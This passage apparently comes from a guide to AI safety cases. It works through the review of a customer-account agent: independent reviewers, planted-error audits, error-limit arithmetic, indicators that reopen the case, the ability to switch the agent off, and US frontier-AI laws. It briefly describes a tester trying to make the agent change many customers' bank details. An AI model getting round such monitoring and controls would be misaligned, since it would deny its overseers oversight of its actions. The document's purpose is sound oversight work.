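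Less than two weeks after publishing the guidelines, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues were now afraid to disagree openly or to work with outside experts. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI accused the three of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who expect to lose their jobs for objecting frankly will soften their objections, and the board will not be able to tell that they have done so.

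### Choosing reviewers and giving them access

For the customer-account agent, the board should choose the reviewers, because the product team would be tempted to pick people who are easy to satisfy. The board needs someone from another part of the company who understands statistics, an experienced member of the customer-service staff who knows how disputes arise, and an outside security tester whose fee doesn't depend on the verdict.

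Lee and colleagues would separate the roles further. A "builder" produces the safety case, a "validator" at a government body or accredited firm checks whether the evidence is authentic and the controls still work, and a "registry" stores each approved version. The registry matters because later reviewers need the old versions to see whether a limit has been loosened or an awkward defeater removed.

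Reviewers should receive the full record of the tests, including runs the testers discarded, and a copy of the agent to attack. They also need to talk to the testers without a manager present. This access can change the verdict or the reasons for it. For instance, METR accepted Anthropic's judgement on automated research largely because of evidence that was not in Anthropic's report.

### Which claims to attack first

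Reviewers don't have time to check everything, and reading from the first page to the last uses up their attention on definitions. They do better to start with an assumption that several claims share. In the agent's argument tree, for example, three goals depend on staff recognising a serious error when they see one.

The reviewers can test this directly by planting 100 known errors among the tasks that the auditors check. Suppose the auditors find 80. They have probably missed a fifth of the real errors in the trial as well, so every error rate that relies on their marking is too low. If the trial seemed to support a limit of 150 listed errors a year, the corrected figure is:

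150 / 0.8 = 187.5

Adding the 50 errors allowed for unlisted failures gives about 238, above the limit of 200. To meet the limit, the company would need a trial that supported an upper bound of 120 errors before correction, since 120/0.8 = 150, which leaves room for the other 50. Even if the trial found no errors, it would need 250,000 tasks instead of 200,000. The company could also train the auditors better and repeat the check.

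Quick checks should also come early, even for claims that look solid. The security tester can spend an afternoon trying to make a copy of the agent change 101 customers' bank details in one night. If the tester succeeds, the claim about mass failures is false and nobody needs to study the rest of the argument for it.

After that, reviewers should read the defeaters that the author marked as refuted. These get less attention than open defeaters, and a refutation may rest on a single sentence that nobody has looked at since it was written.

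### Recording disagreement and deciding what would reverse the decision

Each reviewer should write down a verdict before seeing the others', for the same reason experts do when they estimate a risk. If they still disagree after discussion, the case should keep both opinions in the reviewers' own words, because a summary such as "reviewers were broadly satisfied" can hide open hazards.

For example, the company plans to phone customers on their old number before it changes their bank details. The security tester objects that a fraudster may have taken over the number by persuading the phone network to move it to a new SIM card. The record of this objection would have the following entries:

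- **Claim affected:** Money goes to the wrong person no more than 80 times a year.
- **Evidence that would settle it:** The share of last year's frauds in which the criminal controlled the customer's phone.
- **Author's answer:** This is rare, and the company also notifies customers by email.
- **Reviewer's reply:** Someone who has taken over the phone can often reset the email password too.
- **Decision:** The board accepts the risk or pays for a check with the phone network, and a named director signs.

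Before the review starts, the board should also write down which findings would stop the launch. For example, it might stop the launch if an audit misses more than a tenth of planted errors, or if any trick redirects a refund without the customer receiving a notice. These conditions partly replace the missing pass mark. They also address the sceptics' complaint about tests that can't change anyone's plans. If the board can't name a finding that would stop the launch, the review has no purpose.

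### When an approved case stops holding

Approval applies to the system that the reviewers saw, and four kinds of event should reopen the case.

The most obvious reason to review the case is a new model or tool. The company can ask the model's supplier to keep the tested version available and to give notice before withdrawing it. Staff can also run the same few hundred tasks every day and treat any unexplained change in the answers as if the model had been replaced. A new tool needs just as much care because it can add to the list of harms even if the model stays the same, as permission to close accounts would.

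An assumption can also fail even if the agent hasn't changed. The notices to customers work only if the old contact details are right, so the company has to reopen the argument if many emails start to bounce.

Reviewers should reopen the case after an incident, even if nobody lost money, and after an incident at another company that uses the same model. They should ask which of the case's claims the incident contradicts. If it contradicts none of them, the argument probably has a gap.

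Finally, a safety margin can run out, so a developer that relies on one should put its expiry date on the front page.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Cârlan and colleagues, proposed software to help review a safety case. It would link each claim to current data about the system, check whether the parts of the argument are consistent, and show staff which claims need revision when something changes. The team borrowed safety performance indicators from UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or unsupported, even if there has been no accident.

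The agent's tree already contains most of the thresholds.

| Claim | What staff count | Result that reopens the case |
|---|---|---|
| Listed failures cause no more than 150 serious errors a year | Listed serious errors in a month | 20 |
| No more than 5 new kinds of failure appear in a year | New kinds in the past 12 months | 6 |
| Staff stop each new kind within 10 serious errors | Serious errors before staff stopped it | 11 |
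| No failure changes more than 100 customers' bank details in a night | Wrong changes of bank details in a night | 101 |

The first row allows for chance variation. A limit of 150 errors a year is 12.5 a month, and an agent averaging exactly that would make 20 or more errors in about 3% of months. If it got worse and averaged 300 errors a year, it would reach 20 in about 87% of months, so staff would probably know within weeks.

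A cautious launch makes this harder. If the agent handles only a tenth of the tasks, its limit is 1.25 listed errors a month, and the alarm has to go off at about 4. An agent with twice the permitted error rate would set it off in only about a quarter of months. The small launch still does much less harm, but the board should not treat two or three months without an alarm as sufficient reason to expand.

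Indicators can only cover claims that someone wrote down, and they don't count errors that nobody notices. Cârlan and colleagues also stressed that the initial argument must still be right, particularly when the possible harm is severe.

The company also has to be able to switch the agent off. If each of the agent's 27,000 daily tasks takes a person five minutes, replacing it for a day takes 2,250 hours, or about 300 employees. A company that has laid those people off can't act on its alarms. To avoid this, the company could keep some of them, or agree beforehand that the agent will only answer questions while staff handle the most urgent changes.

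### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and normally have to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks from January 2027, and incident reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

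None of these laws requires a safety case. A framework describes what a company does with all its models and doesn't have to include an argument that any one of them is safe enough. If the framework is poor, a company could follow it perfectly and still release a dangerous model. An audit that checked only whether the company had followed the framework would not reveal the problem.

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to justifying why a model's risks are acceptable and to stating the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both Californian law and the European code, includes this commitment. It also allows for a safety margin, because OpenAI has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. But the final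 decision is a "holistic judgment", and the code doesn't require a chain of claims and evidence that would let a reviewer find a weak step in the reasoning.

The rules may become stricter. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and for state laws until Congress acts. None of the three state laws would apply to the company with the customer-account agent, because it doesn't train frontier models. Its safety case is voluntary, but the frameworks and reports that its supplier has to publish will give the company some evidence.

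### A checklist for the agent

The company has narrowed its plan to a first stage, repeated the drill with faults that customers would previously have missed, and finished its review. Before the final meeting, the board fills in one page.

| Question | Answer for the agent | Ready? |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly would the company launch? | One version of the model, for a tenth of the tasks and small refunds only | Yes |
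| Where does the limit come from? | An audit of the staff, who made 20 serious errors per million tasks | Yes |
| Did the auditors count the same errors for staff and agent? | Yes, including refunds to a customer's former husband | Yes |
| Do the tests support the limit on listed failures? | No. After correction for missed errors they support 188 a year at full volume, and the limit is 150 | No |
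| What limits the harm from unlisted failures? | Customers receive a notice of every change, and in the new drill staff stopped each fault within 10 errors | Yes |
| Could one fault hit many accounts in a night? | The software stops at 100 changes of bank details, and the tester could not get past it | Yes |
| Is there another safety measure worth its cost? | Review of every refund would cost 15 times its benefit | Yes |
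| Who tried to prove the case wrong? | Three reviewers with the full test record and a copy of the agent | Yes |
| Which objections are still open? | Fraudsters who take over a customer's phone number | No |
| What would reopen the case? | The four indicators, scaled down for the first stage, or any new model, tool or incident | Yes |
| Who does the work if the agent stops? | About 30 employees, enough for a tenth of the tasks | Yes |
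| When does the approval end? | After six months, or earlier if the supplier changes the model | Yes |

Because two answers are still "no", the board postpones the launch. The agent stays in the trial, where an employee approves everything it does. Meanwhile, the testers extend the run and the company finds out what a check with the phone networks would cost.
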